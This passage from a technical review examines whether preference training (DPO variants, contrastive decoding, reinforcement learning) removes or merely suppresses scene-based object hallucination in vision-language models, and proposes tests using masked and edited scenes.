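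OPA-DPO adds a fine-tuning step before DPO. The model answers a prompt about a picture, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections and on reference answers then makes both more probable. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the frozen copy that DPO compares against.

Fine-tuning and DPO together seem to reduce hallucinations by more than their separate effects would suggest. On AMBER, a benchmark with detailed object labels, 34.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucination before training. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 23.2%, DPO alone to 22.6%, and the two together to 11.6%. If each stage had cut the rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 15%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the same calculation gives 18.5%, but the actual rate was 12.8%.

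Another method, RLAIF-V, has the model write both responses and a second model choose between them. The chosen response is then always one that the model could have written. But Yang, Luo and colleagues point out that an error present in both responses goes uncorrected. This matters most where the prior is strongest. If a model mentions the missing sink in 95% of its descriptions, then in about 60% of batches of ten, every description will mention it.

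### Pairs that differ in one sentence

DPO compares whole responses, so if a rejected description contains nine true statements and one false one, training makes all ten less probable, except any that the chosen response repeats. SENTINEL, the training method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, limits the comparison to a single sentence.

The model writes several versions of the next sentence in a description, and two object detectors check every object named. A sentence can be the chosen one if both detectors find every object in it, or the rejected one if both miss the same object. When the detectors disagree about an object, the method ignores it. The method then adds a correct sentence to the description and repeats the process. The two sentences in each pair therefore follow the same text, and the loss covers only those sentences.

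Several comparisons support this design. When GPT-4 rewrote the sentences, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a false object rose from 4.3% to 4.8%, and a general-ability score fell from 32.6 to 31.3. When the preceding text in the training pairs contained a hallucinated sentence, that share was 14.3%. Using their own method, HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues measured 12.5% with whole-response pairs and 4.0% with sentence pairs. Working by sentence also produced more pairs from each picture, which may explain part of that difference.

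SENTINEL still compares two responses to one picture, so making "sink" less likely in general can satisfy its objective. Whether training rewards this shortcut depends on the data. If the chosen sentences mention sinks in kitchens that have one about as often as the rejected sentences mention sinks in kitchens that don't, training doesn't reward avoiding the word. A researcher can count both kinds of mention before training.

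### Pairs from scenes with an object removed

HII-DPO targets errors that occur where the prior is strong. Yang and colleagues applied the masking and filtering steps from their benchmark to 8,000 Visual Genome photographs and kept the pictures on which the model to be trained made errors. They built preference pairs from the model's own sentences about these pictures, each with a rejected sentence that names an absent object and a chosen one that does not.

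They argue that this can work by strengthening the evidence, weakening the prior, or both. But the loss is plain DPO on the masked picture, so learning to routinely leave expected objects out of descriptions would also lower it.

On ordinary photographs, most of the benefit came from masking objects, even when the masks were chosen at random. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a false object was 52.7% before training, 9.3% after training with random masks and 4.0% after training with pictures selected for the model's errors. Selection mattered more on the researchers' own masked test scenes, where the error rates in descriptions were 68.6%, 37.2% and 18.8%, in the same order. This is consistent with the selected pictures targeting the prior, although the same pipeline produced the training and test scenes.

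### Pairs based on perception

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that attend to the right part of a picture but misread it. It uses the model's attention to find the region that seems most relevant to the question. The model writes the chosen response from the picture plus an enlarged crop of that region, and the rejected response from the picture with the region partly erased. An extra loss term rewards the model when the chosen response is more probable with the crop than with the region partly erased. The method needs no human corrections.

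On questions about text in pictures where the model's attention was already well focused on the answer, the method raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.1%. Accuracy was 65.7% after DPO with human corrections. This suggests that the method improves how the model uses what it attends to, although the set of well-focused cases may differ between models.

For a missing sink, the method would help only if the model already attended to the worktop. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, warn of a similar problem in methods that weight training by the model's own estimate of which words depend on the image. These methods reinforce visual cues the model already detects well and neglect details it has trouble detecting.

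P²-DPO also trains models to cope with noisy pictures. The chosen response comes from the clean picture and the rejected one from a noisy copy, but during training the model is given only the noisy copy. If the details are still readable, this teaches the model to read them despite the noise. If they aren't, it rewards the model for stating details it can't see, which is easiest to do by guessing from the prior. Zhang, Li and colleagues report correct answers about pictures so degraded that people found them hard to make out. They present this as robustness, but the model could also have guessed correctly from the prior.

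### Reinforcement learning that rewards dependence on the image

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and receives a reward for good ones. For maths and science questions, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model can earn it by guessing well from the text.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested three medical models trained with reinforcement learning and found that they were hardly more accurate with a slide than with a blank image. Patho-R1, for example, scored 41.7% with the slide and 39.8% without it. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes it, since several models trained in other ways did no better.

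PAPO, a method from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, adds a reward for depending on the image:

$$\text{objective}=\text{usual objective}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid v_{\text{masked}},x)\big]$$

The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities given the full image and those given a copy with a random 60% of its patches hidden. The constant *γ* sets the term's weight. Other terms, omitted here, keep training stable.

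Adding the term to otherwise identical training raised average accuracy across tests of maths, logic, counting and other reasoning from 47.9% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7B version. The 7B model's accuracy at counting objects in computer-generated scenes rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's largest overall gain, from 55.0% to 63.2%, is less informative because the comparison model broke down late in training.

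Weighting the divergence term too heavily lowers accuracy. Doubling its weight, *γ*, from 0.02 to 0.04 reduced the 3B model's average accuracy to 34.4%. The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without giving better answers. One 7B model that broke down in this way filled its reasoning with unrelated words.

None of these tests measured object hallucination. A model can depend on the image and still hallucinate, for example by inferring an absent sink from a stove and cabinets. Hiding the stove and cabinets would make "sink" less probable, so the added term would favour the inference unless the reward for correct answers outweighed it.

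### The cost in general ability

Training a model not to mention objects that are absent from an image can make it worse at other tasks. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B using four general tests: VQAv2 (questions about everyday photographs), TextVQA (reading text in pictures), ScienceQA (school science questions), and MM-Vet (a mixture of skills). Re-Align resembles mDPO and uses a similar picture from a collection as the worse image.

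| Training | VQAv2 | TextVQA | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| Re-Align | 71.9 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 28.8 |
| mDPO | not given | 47.3 | 67.3 | not given |
| RLAIF-V | 75.2 | 55.1 | 68.2 | 29.9 |
| SENTINEL | 78.4 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 32.6 |
| HII-DPO | 77.8 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL with added image comparisons | 77.0 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 32.2 |

The two methods that compare images, Re-Align and mDPO, lost more than 10 points on TextVQA. SENTINEL and HII-DPO lost nothing on that test and improved on two others. The image comparisons may not have caused the losses, because the methods also differ in other ways. The mDPO recipe goes through the data three times with a learning rate of 0.00001, 50 times the rate SENTINEL uses for a single pass. Larger updates could damage general ability regardless of what the pairs contain. RLAIF-V, which doesn't compare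 images, also lost 3 points on TextVQA.

The last row gives a fairer estimate. Yang and colleagues added image comparisons to SENTINEL's training data, with the original photograph as the better image and the masked one as the worse. False objects became rarer, but all four general scores fell, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. Comparing images therefore seems to lower general scores, but by much less than 10 points, at least when the worse image lacks only one kind of object.

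Newer models' scores on general benchmarks changed less consistently after HII-DPO training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, improved from 77.7 to 78.4 on TextVQA but fell from 72.0 to 69.8 on MM-Vet.

### Why a mostly true description is a bad thing to penalize

Yang and colleagues attribute the drawback to what an image comparison penalizes. Suppose the chosen description of an unaltered kitchen mentions a stove, cabinets, a window and a sink, and the worse image is the same kitchen with the sink masked. Making the description less probable for the masked image reduces the loss. Only the mention of the sink is now false, but the description's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so making "stove" or "cabinets" less probable also reduces the loss, even though both are still visible.

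A model trained this way can learn to be cautious, writing shorter descriptions and leaving out anything uncertain, because training might penalize each extra statement. OPA-DPO offers some support for this. Without its image-comparison term, the 7B model mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image, but it also began to repeat itself in 15.7% of its answers.

Yang and colleagues argue that the same penalty can erode useful knowledge. A model that recognizes a half-hidden tap partly because the tap is in a kitchen is using the prior well. If training repeatedly makes true and plausible statements less probable when part of a picture is missing, it may discourage this kind of inference. Reading a blurred word on a sign also depends on knowing which words are likely, so discouraging such inference might explain some of the losses on TextVQA, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

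A more precise comparison would use only the statement that the edit made false, such as "There is a sink below the window." Better still, each image could have its own chosen response, with "a plain worktop" for the edited kitchen and "a sink" for the original. If half the training pairs were of each kind, a model that lowers the log-odds of a sink by 3 in every kitchen would reduce its loss to 0.55 on the edited pictures but increase it to 0.85 on the originals. The average, 0.70, is slightly worse than the starting loss of 0.69. A model that lowers the log-odds by 3 where the worktop is bare and raises them by 3 where there is a sink would reduce the loss to 0.55 on both.

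As with test images, the originals would have to go through the same editing software as the edited ones. Repeating the training without images would then be a useful check. If the pairs are perfectly balanced, a model trained without images can't learn which kitchens have a sink, so any improvement on the training pairs would mean the text contains a clue. Even with balanced pairs, the model would learn the distinction only for the kinds of prompt in the training data.

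## What removal and suppression of the prior would each predict

To judge a model after preference training, a researcher needs to know in advance which results would differ between removal and suppression.

### Exact definitions

Removal lets the model keep its knowledge that kitchens usually have sinks, but ends the influence of that knowledge on reports about clear pictures. A researcher can measure the influence by showing the same bare worktop in two different rooms:

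$$\text{scene effect}=P(\text{claims a sink}\mid\text{worktop, kitchen},q)-P(\text{claims a sink}\mid\text{worktop, workshop},q)$$

Here *q* is the prompt, and the workshop stands for any room that doesn't suggest a sink.

Training has removed the prior if the scene effect is close to zero for every scene and every form of question, and the model still reports sinks that are in view. The second condition rules out a model that never mentions sinks, because its scene effect is zero too. Training has only suppressed the prior if the scene effect is small under some conditions, such as in detailed descriptions, and about as large as before under others. Training has partially removed the prior if the scene effect shrinks everywhere without reaching zero.

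Removal is a claim about all scenes and questions, so no finite test can prove it. A model that makes no false reports about 300 independent pictures could still have a true error rate of about 1%. A single large scene effect that recurs on new pictures would show that removal is incomplete.

### Three changes that look the same in descriptions

In the edited kitchen, the model starts with log-odds of +1 (a prior of +3 and evidence of −2) and falsely claims a sink 73% of the time. Smaller versions of the three changes described earlier would each bring the log-odds in descriptions down to −1, or 27%:

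- The prior falls by 2, from +3 to +1.
- The weight on the evidence doubles, which takes the evidence term from −2 to −4.
- The model subtracts 2 whenever the prompt asks for a description.

The table shows how often the model would claim a sink in five tests. A half-hidden sink contributes +0.5 of evidence, and the workshop has a prior of 0.

| Test | Before training | Weaker prior | Doubled evidence | Description penalty |
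|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the edited kitchen | 73% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Existence question about the edited kitchen | 73% | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| Existence question about a kitchen, with no picture | 95% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| Describe a kitchen with a half-hidden sink | 97% | 82% | 98% | 82% |
| Describe the same bare worktop in a workshop | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |

If training only penalized mentioning the object in descriptions, false claims return to 73% when the model is asked directly whether the object is present. When the model answers without the image, it says yes 73% of the time if training weakened the prior, and 95% if training doubled the weight of the visual evidence. This comparison works only if the prompt says that the room is a kitchen.

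None of these changes removes the scene effect completely. In descriptions, it falls from 61 percentage points to 15 with the weaker prior and to 25 with either of the other two changes. Further training of the same kind could remove the rest in two of the three cases. With the prior at 0, the kitchen would have no effect. With five times the original weight on the evidence, the model would claim a sink less than 0.1% of the time, even with the prior at +3. A description penalty of any size would leave the answer to the existence question unchanged.

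A high blind answer is therefore no argument against removal. It shows that the model has kept its general knowledge, which the definition allows.

### Contrastive decoding as a known case of suppression

Some methods reduce false objects without any training. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so the prior must still be there, and their results are a clear example of what suppression looks like.

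Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced one of the best known, VCD. At each step the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. VCD then combines the scores:

$$\text{corrected score}=(1+\alpha)\times\text{score with picture}-\alpha\times\text{score with noisy copy}$$

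The constant *α* is usually 1. The noise is meant to weaken the visual evidence but not the prior, so that subtracting the second score cancels part of the prior. In support of this, Leng and colleagues found that noise made models more likely to name objects that often appear with a dining table. Ren and colleagues' method, NoLan, omits the picture instead of adding noise.

In the edited kitchen, the log-odds are +1 with the picture and +3 from the prior alone. The corrected value is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, exactly as if the weight on the evidence had doubled:

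$$2(\text{prior}+\text{evidence})-\text{prior}=\text{prior}+2\times\text{evidence}$$

While the correction is running, the model would give every answer in the "doubled evidence" column. Without it, the rate of false claims would return to 73%. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these two cases, so a researcher should use the same decoding method before and after preference training and report results obtained without any correction.

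The calculation also assumes that the second score contains the whole prior. If the model's log-odds without a clear picture are −1, favouring "no", the corrected value is 2 × 1 − (−1) = +3, and the rate of false claims rises from 73% to 95%.

Existence questions seem to produce this problem. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE questions, half of which have "yes" as the right answer. On the random MSCOCO questions, the model answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the clear picture and only 28.2% with VCD's noisy copy. Subtracting the noisy scores therefore raised the share of "yes" answers to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% because the model had been answering "no" too often. On adversarial questions about another set of photographs, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%,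 and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling models to answer "yes" if possible produced gains on POPE similar to those from contrastive decoding.

VCD also discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model assigned a probability of 8.8% to a wrong "yes" and 91.2% to "no". The cutoff was 9.1%, so VCD discarded "yes" and the error rate fell from 8.8% to zero before any subtraction. It is therefore safer to compare the model's probabilities than its sampled answers.

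In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) removed this filter and measured the subtraction alone. Their questions about 2,000 MSCOCO photographs each offered five objects to choose from, including false options that often appear with the objects shown. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's correction favoured the real object over the false ones in only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the model's internal image features instead of the picture, favoured the real object in 98.3% of questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%. Contrastive decoding can therefore work well, depending on what the second score contains. These results pool likely and unlikely false objects, so they don't show how much of the gain came from countering co-occurrence.

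Other methods edit the model's activations as it writes. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, argue that reducing the components associated with false objects can also discard useful visual information. They instead move these components towards values typical of accurate descriptions, which lowered the share of captions with a false object by 14% to 47% in three models. They call this repair, but it too does not change the weights and works only while the intervention is running.

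### What DPO did to toxic language

Preference training changes the weights, so it could in principle remove a tendency. The best-known study of whether it does concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small text-only language model, on pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts designed to provoke abusive text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

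Lee and colleagues first located neurons that promote toxic words. A neuron in this kind of model adds a fixed list of numbers to the running calculation whenever it is active, and some of these lists make swear words or insults more probable. After DPO, the lists were almost identical to the originals, but the neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted their input. The researchers describe this as a bypass. When they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

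This shows that the trained model could still produce toxic language. It is weaker evidence that the intervention undid the bypass, since amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic. Applying the same tenfold increase to the original model would show how much of the rise came from amplification alone.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, replied that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the rest came from slight shifts spread across the whole network. When they copied the post-DPO activity of every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, a little over half of all neurons, they reproduced 85% to 121% of the fall. Figures above 100% are possible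 because the selection left out the neurons that had moved toward toxicity.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues still conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful capability, but their measurements show where the change happened, not how easily someone could reverse it. Removing a tendency that depends on the whole network might also require small changes throughout it. Nearly unchanged weights are therefore weak evidence of suppression on their own, and Lee and colleagues' restoration of toxicity is stronger evidence.

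The analogy with the missing sink holds in one important respect. In both cases, DPO uses the same loss and discourages large departures from the original model, so it is likely to make small changes that bypass a tendency.

The comparison with toxicity fails in two other respects. A text-only model has no image input, so DPO couldn't reduce toxicity by making it rely more on visual evidence. And insults were never the preferred response in the toxicity data, whereas "sink" is the right word for most kitchens. A general shift away from the word would make the model miss sinks that are present, and training pairs that include real sinks would penalize that shift. The internal findings also differ in meaning, because intact toxic neurons suggest that the unwanted capability survives, while an intact association between kitchens and sinks is knowledge that a model should keep.

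A closer precedent in vision is *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), which tested 12 methods for making an image classifier forget a category. Most only suppressed the classifier's knowledge of the category, and the researchers could restore nearly the original accuracy from the network's deeper layers. But those methods were designed to erase knowledge, rather than to stop it from overriding an image.

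### A test plan

The table sets out what to expect from each test if training has removed the prior's influence and if it has only suppressed it.

| Test | After removal | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes and objects that were not in the training data | False reports fall about as much as on familiar ones | Much of the improvement disappears |
| Other forms of question | False reports are rare in every form | The old error rate returns in some forms |
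| Matched images | The model still reports real sinks | The model may miss real sinks, especially half-hidden ones |
| Blind answers | May stay high or fall | Usually stay high |
| Internal measurements | The worktop has more effect on the answer, or the room has less | Both have the same effect as before, and something else lowers the score |
| Long answers and supplied openings | The kitchen adds no more false sinks than a workshop does | False sinks return in kitchens |
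| Brief further training on unrelated pictures | False sinks stay rare | False sinks return quickly |

**Unseen scenes and objects.** The test needs scenes and objects that were absent from training, not just new photographs. Yang and colleagues used separate training and test sets for HII-DPO, but both covered the same 80 types of object. A stricter test would leave all kitchens and all sinks out of the training data. Even then, success with one kind of expectation may not extend to another. Results from Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a difference in model size rather than preference training. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual answer to 62.1% of questions about missing parts, while the larger 32B version did so for only 23.1%. On questions about altered counts, the two rates were similar (83.2% and 85.8%).

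Besides descriptions and existence questions, the test should include indirect questions such as "Could someone wash up in this room?" That question doesn't mention a sink or assume there is one, and it is unlikely to resemble the training prompts.

Among matched images, a sink in plain view makes too easy a test. With +2 of evidence, the description penalty would lower correct mentions only from 99% to 95%, which a small test could miss. For a half-hidden sink, the same penalty would lower them from 97% to 82%. A weaker prior has the same effect, so a drop on half-hidden sinks doesn't prove suppression. But if people can easily recognize the sink, a large drop means training has made the model less accurate, whatever happened to the prior.

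Blind answers, given without a picture, show how the training worked. If the blind answer falls from 95% to 73%, the training has weakened the association, and the model will probably guess less accurately when a picture is blurred. If it stays at 95% but the false reports disappear, either the evidence now outweighs the prior or something is blocking the prior, and the other tests are needed to tell which. A model that has learned to decline questions without a picture gives no usable blind answer, although its probabilities for "yes" and "no" may still help.

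Probes and patching can compare the model's internals before and after training. The main question is whether the mechanism that now lowers the "sink" score depends on the worktop. If it appears whenever the prompt asks for a description, even for a kitchen with a sink, it is a penalty. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of a small artificial network, recommends measuring the size of an output separately from how well it still distinguishes between cases. In the kitchen example, the description penalty lowers every score by 2, but the difference in log-odds between the kitchen and the workshop stays at 3. With a weaker prior, that difference falls to 1. The study does not establish that large models behave like its small one.

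**Long answers and supplied openings.** A researcher can ask for 500 words, or write the start of the description and let the model continue. The opening shouldn't name a sink, since that would test whether the model accepts a false premise. The test also needs a control, because openings can cause errors in any model. When Chen, Li and colleagues added descriptive detail to an opening without naming more objects, the share of continuations with a false object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, even though the continuations didn't get longer. The share of mentioned objects that were false barely changed (23.7% and 24.1%), so the extra detail may mainly have led the model to name more objects. A fair comparison uses the same opening and length for the kitchen and the workshop.

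Brief further training could help show whether the prior was removed or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 examples undid a language model's safety training. The examples used here should contain no kitchens and no sinks. Otherwise the model could relearn the prior from the new data, and the error's return would not be evidence that the prior had survived. As a comparison, the researcher could teach the model a new false pairing, such as suitcases in offices. If the model starts reporting false sinks again after far fewer examples than it needs to learn the new pairing, the prior was probably still there.

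### A model that learns to expect the exception

A model trained on many edited kitchens could learn that kitchens in pictures usually lack a sink. Suppose its prior falls from +3 to −1. With the evidence still at −2, the log-odds are −3, and the model falsely claims a sink only 5% of the time. That rate is lower than any of the three changes above produced, for both descriptions and existence questions. But the model is no better at reading the picture, and it now reports a clearly visible sink 73% of the time instead of 99%, and a half-hidden one 38% of the time instead of 97%.

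This is not removal, because the room still affects the answer. The scene effect has become negative, with the model claiming a sink less often in the kitchen (5%) than in the workshop (12%). The drop in the blind answer from 95% to 27% also shows that this is not removal.

Something similar has already misled researchers. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark meant to penalize models for answering questions about pictures by relying on answers that were common in training. In VQA-CP, answers that are common in training for a given type of question are rare in the test. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that used only the first few words of a question and chose answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. It scored 83% on the test's yes/no questions, better than every published method they compared,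 but 55% on questions distributed like the training data.

Most published work had missed this weakness because researchers checked performance on ordinary questions by retraining their method on a more balanced dataset. The retrained model had no reversed pattern to exploit. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data. For the missing sink, the same model must describe the edited kitchens, the matched images and a large sample of ordinary kitchens, with no retraining in between.

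A balanced design makes it harder for a model to raise its score by expecting exceptions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, where they tried to correct models with worked examples in the prompt and no training. Where possible, they mixed real and altered pictures and made each answer equally common. With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 on real ones, so the model had not simply learned to give unusual answers.

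The results for counting animals' legs were less clear. The same model's accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered animals but fell by 6.3 on real ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to poor counting, which hurts more once a model stops relying on the usual number. A model that had come to expect unusual numbers of legs would show the same pattern. Its wrong answers about real animals could help distinguish the two explanations. Poor counting should cause errors on animals whose legs overlap or are partly hidden, while expecting unusual numbers should also cause errors on animals whose legs are easy to count.

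These results also provide a baseline for preference training. If a model without preference training matches a trained one when given 16 examples in the prompt, it could already read the pictures, and the training may have changed only when the model relies on them.

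## Judging preference-trained models by counterfactual scenes

No published study seems to have run all of these tests on a preference-trained model. The closest results come from Yang and colleagues, who used their masked photographs to test their own and other groups' models. The table compares those results with the usual measure on ordinary photographs, the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a false object. It includes two methods not yet described: HA-DPO, which trains on rejected responses with inserted hallucinations, and HSA-DPO, which accounts for the severity of each error.

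| Model and training | Ordinary photographs: descriptions with a false object | Masked scenes: descriptions that name the masked object | Masked scenes: "yes" when asked about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 52.7% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% |
| Re-Align | 36.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 18.8% | 28.1% |
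| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 46.0% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Re-Align | 38.4% | 51.1% | 39.4% |
| mDPO | 33.3% | 48.3% | 45.6% |
| Plain DPO | 6.7% | 35.0% | 46.2% |
| HSA-DPO | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.3% |
| SENTINEL | 4.5% | 36.5% | 56.8% |
| HII-DPO | 2.9% | 17.5% | 43.8% |

### A large gain that shrinks on masked scenes

For the 7B model, SENTINEL cuts descriptions with a false object by 90% on ordinary photographs, but on masked scenes it cuts false mentions by only 43% and false "yes" answers by only 27%. The 13B results follow the same pattern. Plain DPO reduces these three rates by 85%, 48% and 34%, HSA-DPO by 89%, 58% and 35%, and SENTINEL by 90%, 46% and 18%.

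Comparing percentage reductions exaggerates the contrast, because the same cut in log-odds shrinks a small probability by a larger proportion than a large one. SENTINEL lowered the 7B model's log-odds of naming the masked object by about 1.2. If it had lowered the log-odds of naming each false object in ordinary photographs by the same amount, 20% to 24% of descriptions would still contain a false object. The actual figure is 5.5%, so in log-odds too, the training helped less where the scene suggests a particular absent object. This calculation is rough because it treats all pictures in a set as equally difficult.

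This suggests that preference training does not fully remove the prior's effect. Without that effect, the SENTINEL model would mention a hidden train on a railway no more often than any other hidden object, but it mentions the masked object in nearly two out of five descriptions.

Yang and colleagues' choice of pictures weakens that conclusion. They kept only pictures on which several models without preference training had failed, so the prior is probably unusually strong there. Training that weakened the prior equally everywhere would leave most of the remaining errors in such pictures. The result is therefore consistent with partial removal of the prior as well as suppression, and it doesn't show how often a preference-trained model would err on a typical picture of a kitchen without a sink. A black mask also hides the place where the object would be, so masked pictures don't directly test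 whether the prior still overrides a clear image.

Comparisons between the trained models are safer, because none of them was used to choose the pictures. Their ranking depends on the form of the question. Among the 13B models, Re-Align has the highest error rate on ordinary photographs but the lowest rate of false "yes" answers. SENTINEL has the second-lowest error rate on ordinary photographs but the highest rate of false "yes" answers.

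Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that compare images, such as Re-Align and mDPO, are particularly effective on existence questions. That holds for the 13B model, but in the 7B model they lowered the false "yes" rate by only about 2 points. The 13B result is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the trained models answer "yes" when the object is in plain view.

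### Models that deny an object and then describe it

Three newer models show how misleading one form of question can be. The table gives their results before and after HII-DPO training.

| Model | Names the masked object in a description | Answers "yes" when asked about it | Names any false object in an ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.0% → 15.5% | 4.1% → 4.7% | 15.3% → 2.9% |
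| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0% → 20.0% | 11.5% → 9.0% | 14.3% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0% → 17.4% | 3.6% → 2.2% | 15.0% → 2.8% |

Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's log-odds of claiming that the masked object was present were about 3.2 higher when it described pictures than when it answered questions about them. Both tasks used the same pictures, so the difference must come from the task.

The split resembles suppression, although the model had not yet had HII-DPO training. The split may come from earlier training, or the question may direct the model to look for the object. Yang and colleagues' question also asks about a "visible" object, which may encourage a "no". The model may also deny objects too readily in general, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 30% of the ordinary companion objects in the Causal-HalBench originals. Scores on the matched photographs would help separate these explanations.

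After training, false mentions fell by about two thirds to three quarters. The answers changed much less, partly because they had little room to improve. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the false "yes" rate even rose slightly, by around five answers on about 800 pictures, which could easily be chance.

### What HII-DPO changes, and what remains

HII-DPO gives the best results of any single method on descriptions of the masked scenes, cutting false mentions by almost three quarters in both LLaVA models. It reduced false "yes" answers by 46% in the 7B model and 37% in the 13B model. The trained 13B model still names the masked object in 17.5% of its descriptions and confirms it in 43.8% of its answers. The Qwen models instead make this error more often in descriptions than in answers.

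The training pairs came only from descriptions, so the existence questions test whether the effect carries over to answers. HII-DPO lowered the log-odds of false claims by 2.2 to 2.3 in descriptions and by 1.0 to 1.1 in answers. Some of the effect therefore carries over, since a penalty specific to descriptions would have left the answers unchanged. If training had fully removed the prior's influence, false claims would be rare in both descriptions and answers.

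The part that carries over could still be a general shift towards answering "no". SENTINEL's effect was also about twice as large in descriptions (1.2 to 1.3) as in answers (about 0.6).

HII-DPO has an advantage in this comparison because the same pipeline produced its training pictures and the test. It leads SENTINEL by 19 to 20 points in descriptions of masked scenes, but by only 1.5 points (7B model) and 1.6 points (13B model) on ordinary photographs, where it lacks that advantage.

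The 7B model that Yang and colleagues trained with random masks helps identify the source of that lead. It named the masked object in 37.2% of descriptions and confirmed it in 40.3% of answers. For SENTINEL, whose training doesn't use these masked pictures, the rates were 38.8% and 38.3%.

Familiarity with black masks was therefore not enough to beat SENTINEL. The further drop to 18.8% came from selecting pictures the model had failed on. This selection may have weakened the prior where it was strongest, or it may have taught the model to leave out objects it tends to invent, such as trains and boats. The two explanations predict different results on the unmasked photographs, where a model that had only learned to leave out trains would also miss real ones.

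Adding image comparisons to SENTINEL gave the lowest rates. The 7B model then named the masked object in 8.6% of descriptions and confirmed it in 13.5% of answers. But the masked image was the worse one in every added pair, so the model could also have learned to say less whenever it sees a mask. Inpainted scenes with no visible mask, such as a kitchen with a bare worktop, would test this, but Yang and colleagues did not use them.

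### Whether expected objects lose their advantage

Khayatan and colleagues tested trained models on unedited, unmasked photographs. They asked about objects that were present, absent objects that fit the scene, and absent objects that didn't. They chose the absent objects that fit the scene by how much more often than chance each one appears with the objects in the picture, which avoids POPE's bias towards common objects.

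This design allows a check that the average scores hide. If training weakens the prior, expected absent objects should lose some of their advantage over unrelated ones:

$$\text{advantage}=\log\frac{p_{\text{expected}}}{1-p_{\text{expected}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{unrelated}}}{1-p_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Each *p* is the rate of wrong "yes" answers for that kind of object. If training only makes the model answer "no" more often, both terms fall together and the advantage stays the same. The table applies this formula to the published accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Antidote is an earlier method that Khayatan and colleagues retrained with better settings. Their own method, HalluVL-DPO, gives more weight to pairs whose two responses differ clearly.

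| Training | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for expected absent objects | "Yes" for unrelated absent objects | Advantage of expected objects | False premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 41.5% | 10.8% | 1.8 | 5.9% |
| SENTINEL | 92.1% | 34.6% | 8.6% | 1.7 | 4.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 85.6% | 22.8% | 4.7% | 1.8 | 15.9% |
| Antidote | 94.9% | 46.1% | 11.7% | 1.9 | 81.8% |
| HalluVL-DPO | 84.3% | 18.7% | 4.8% | 1.5 | 84.7% |

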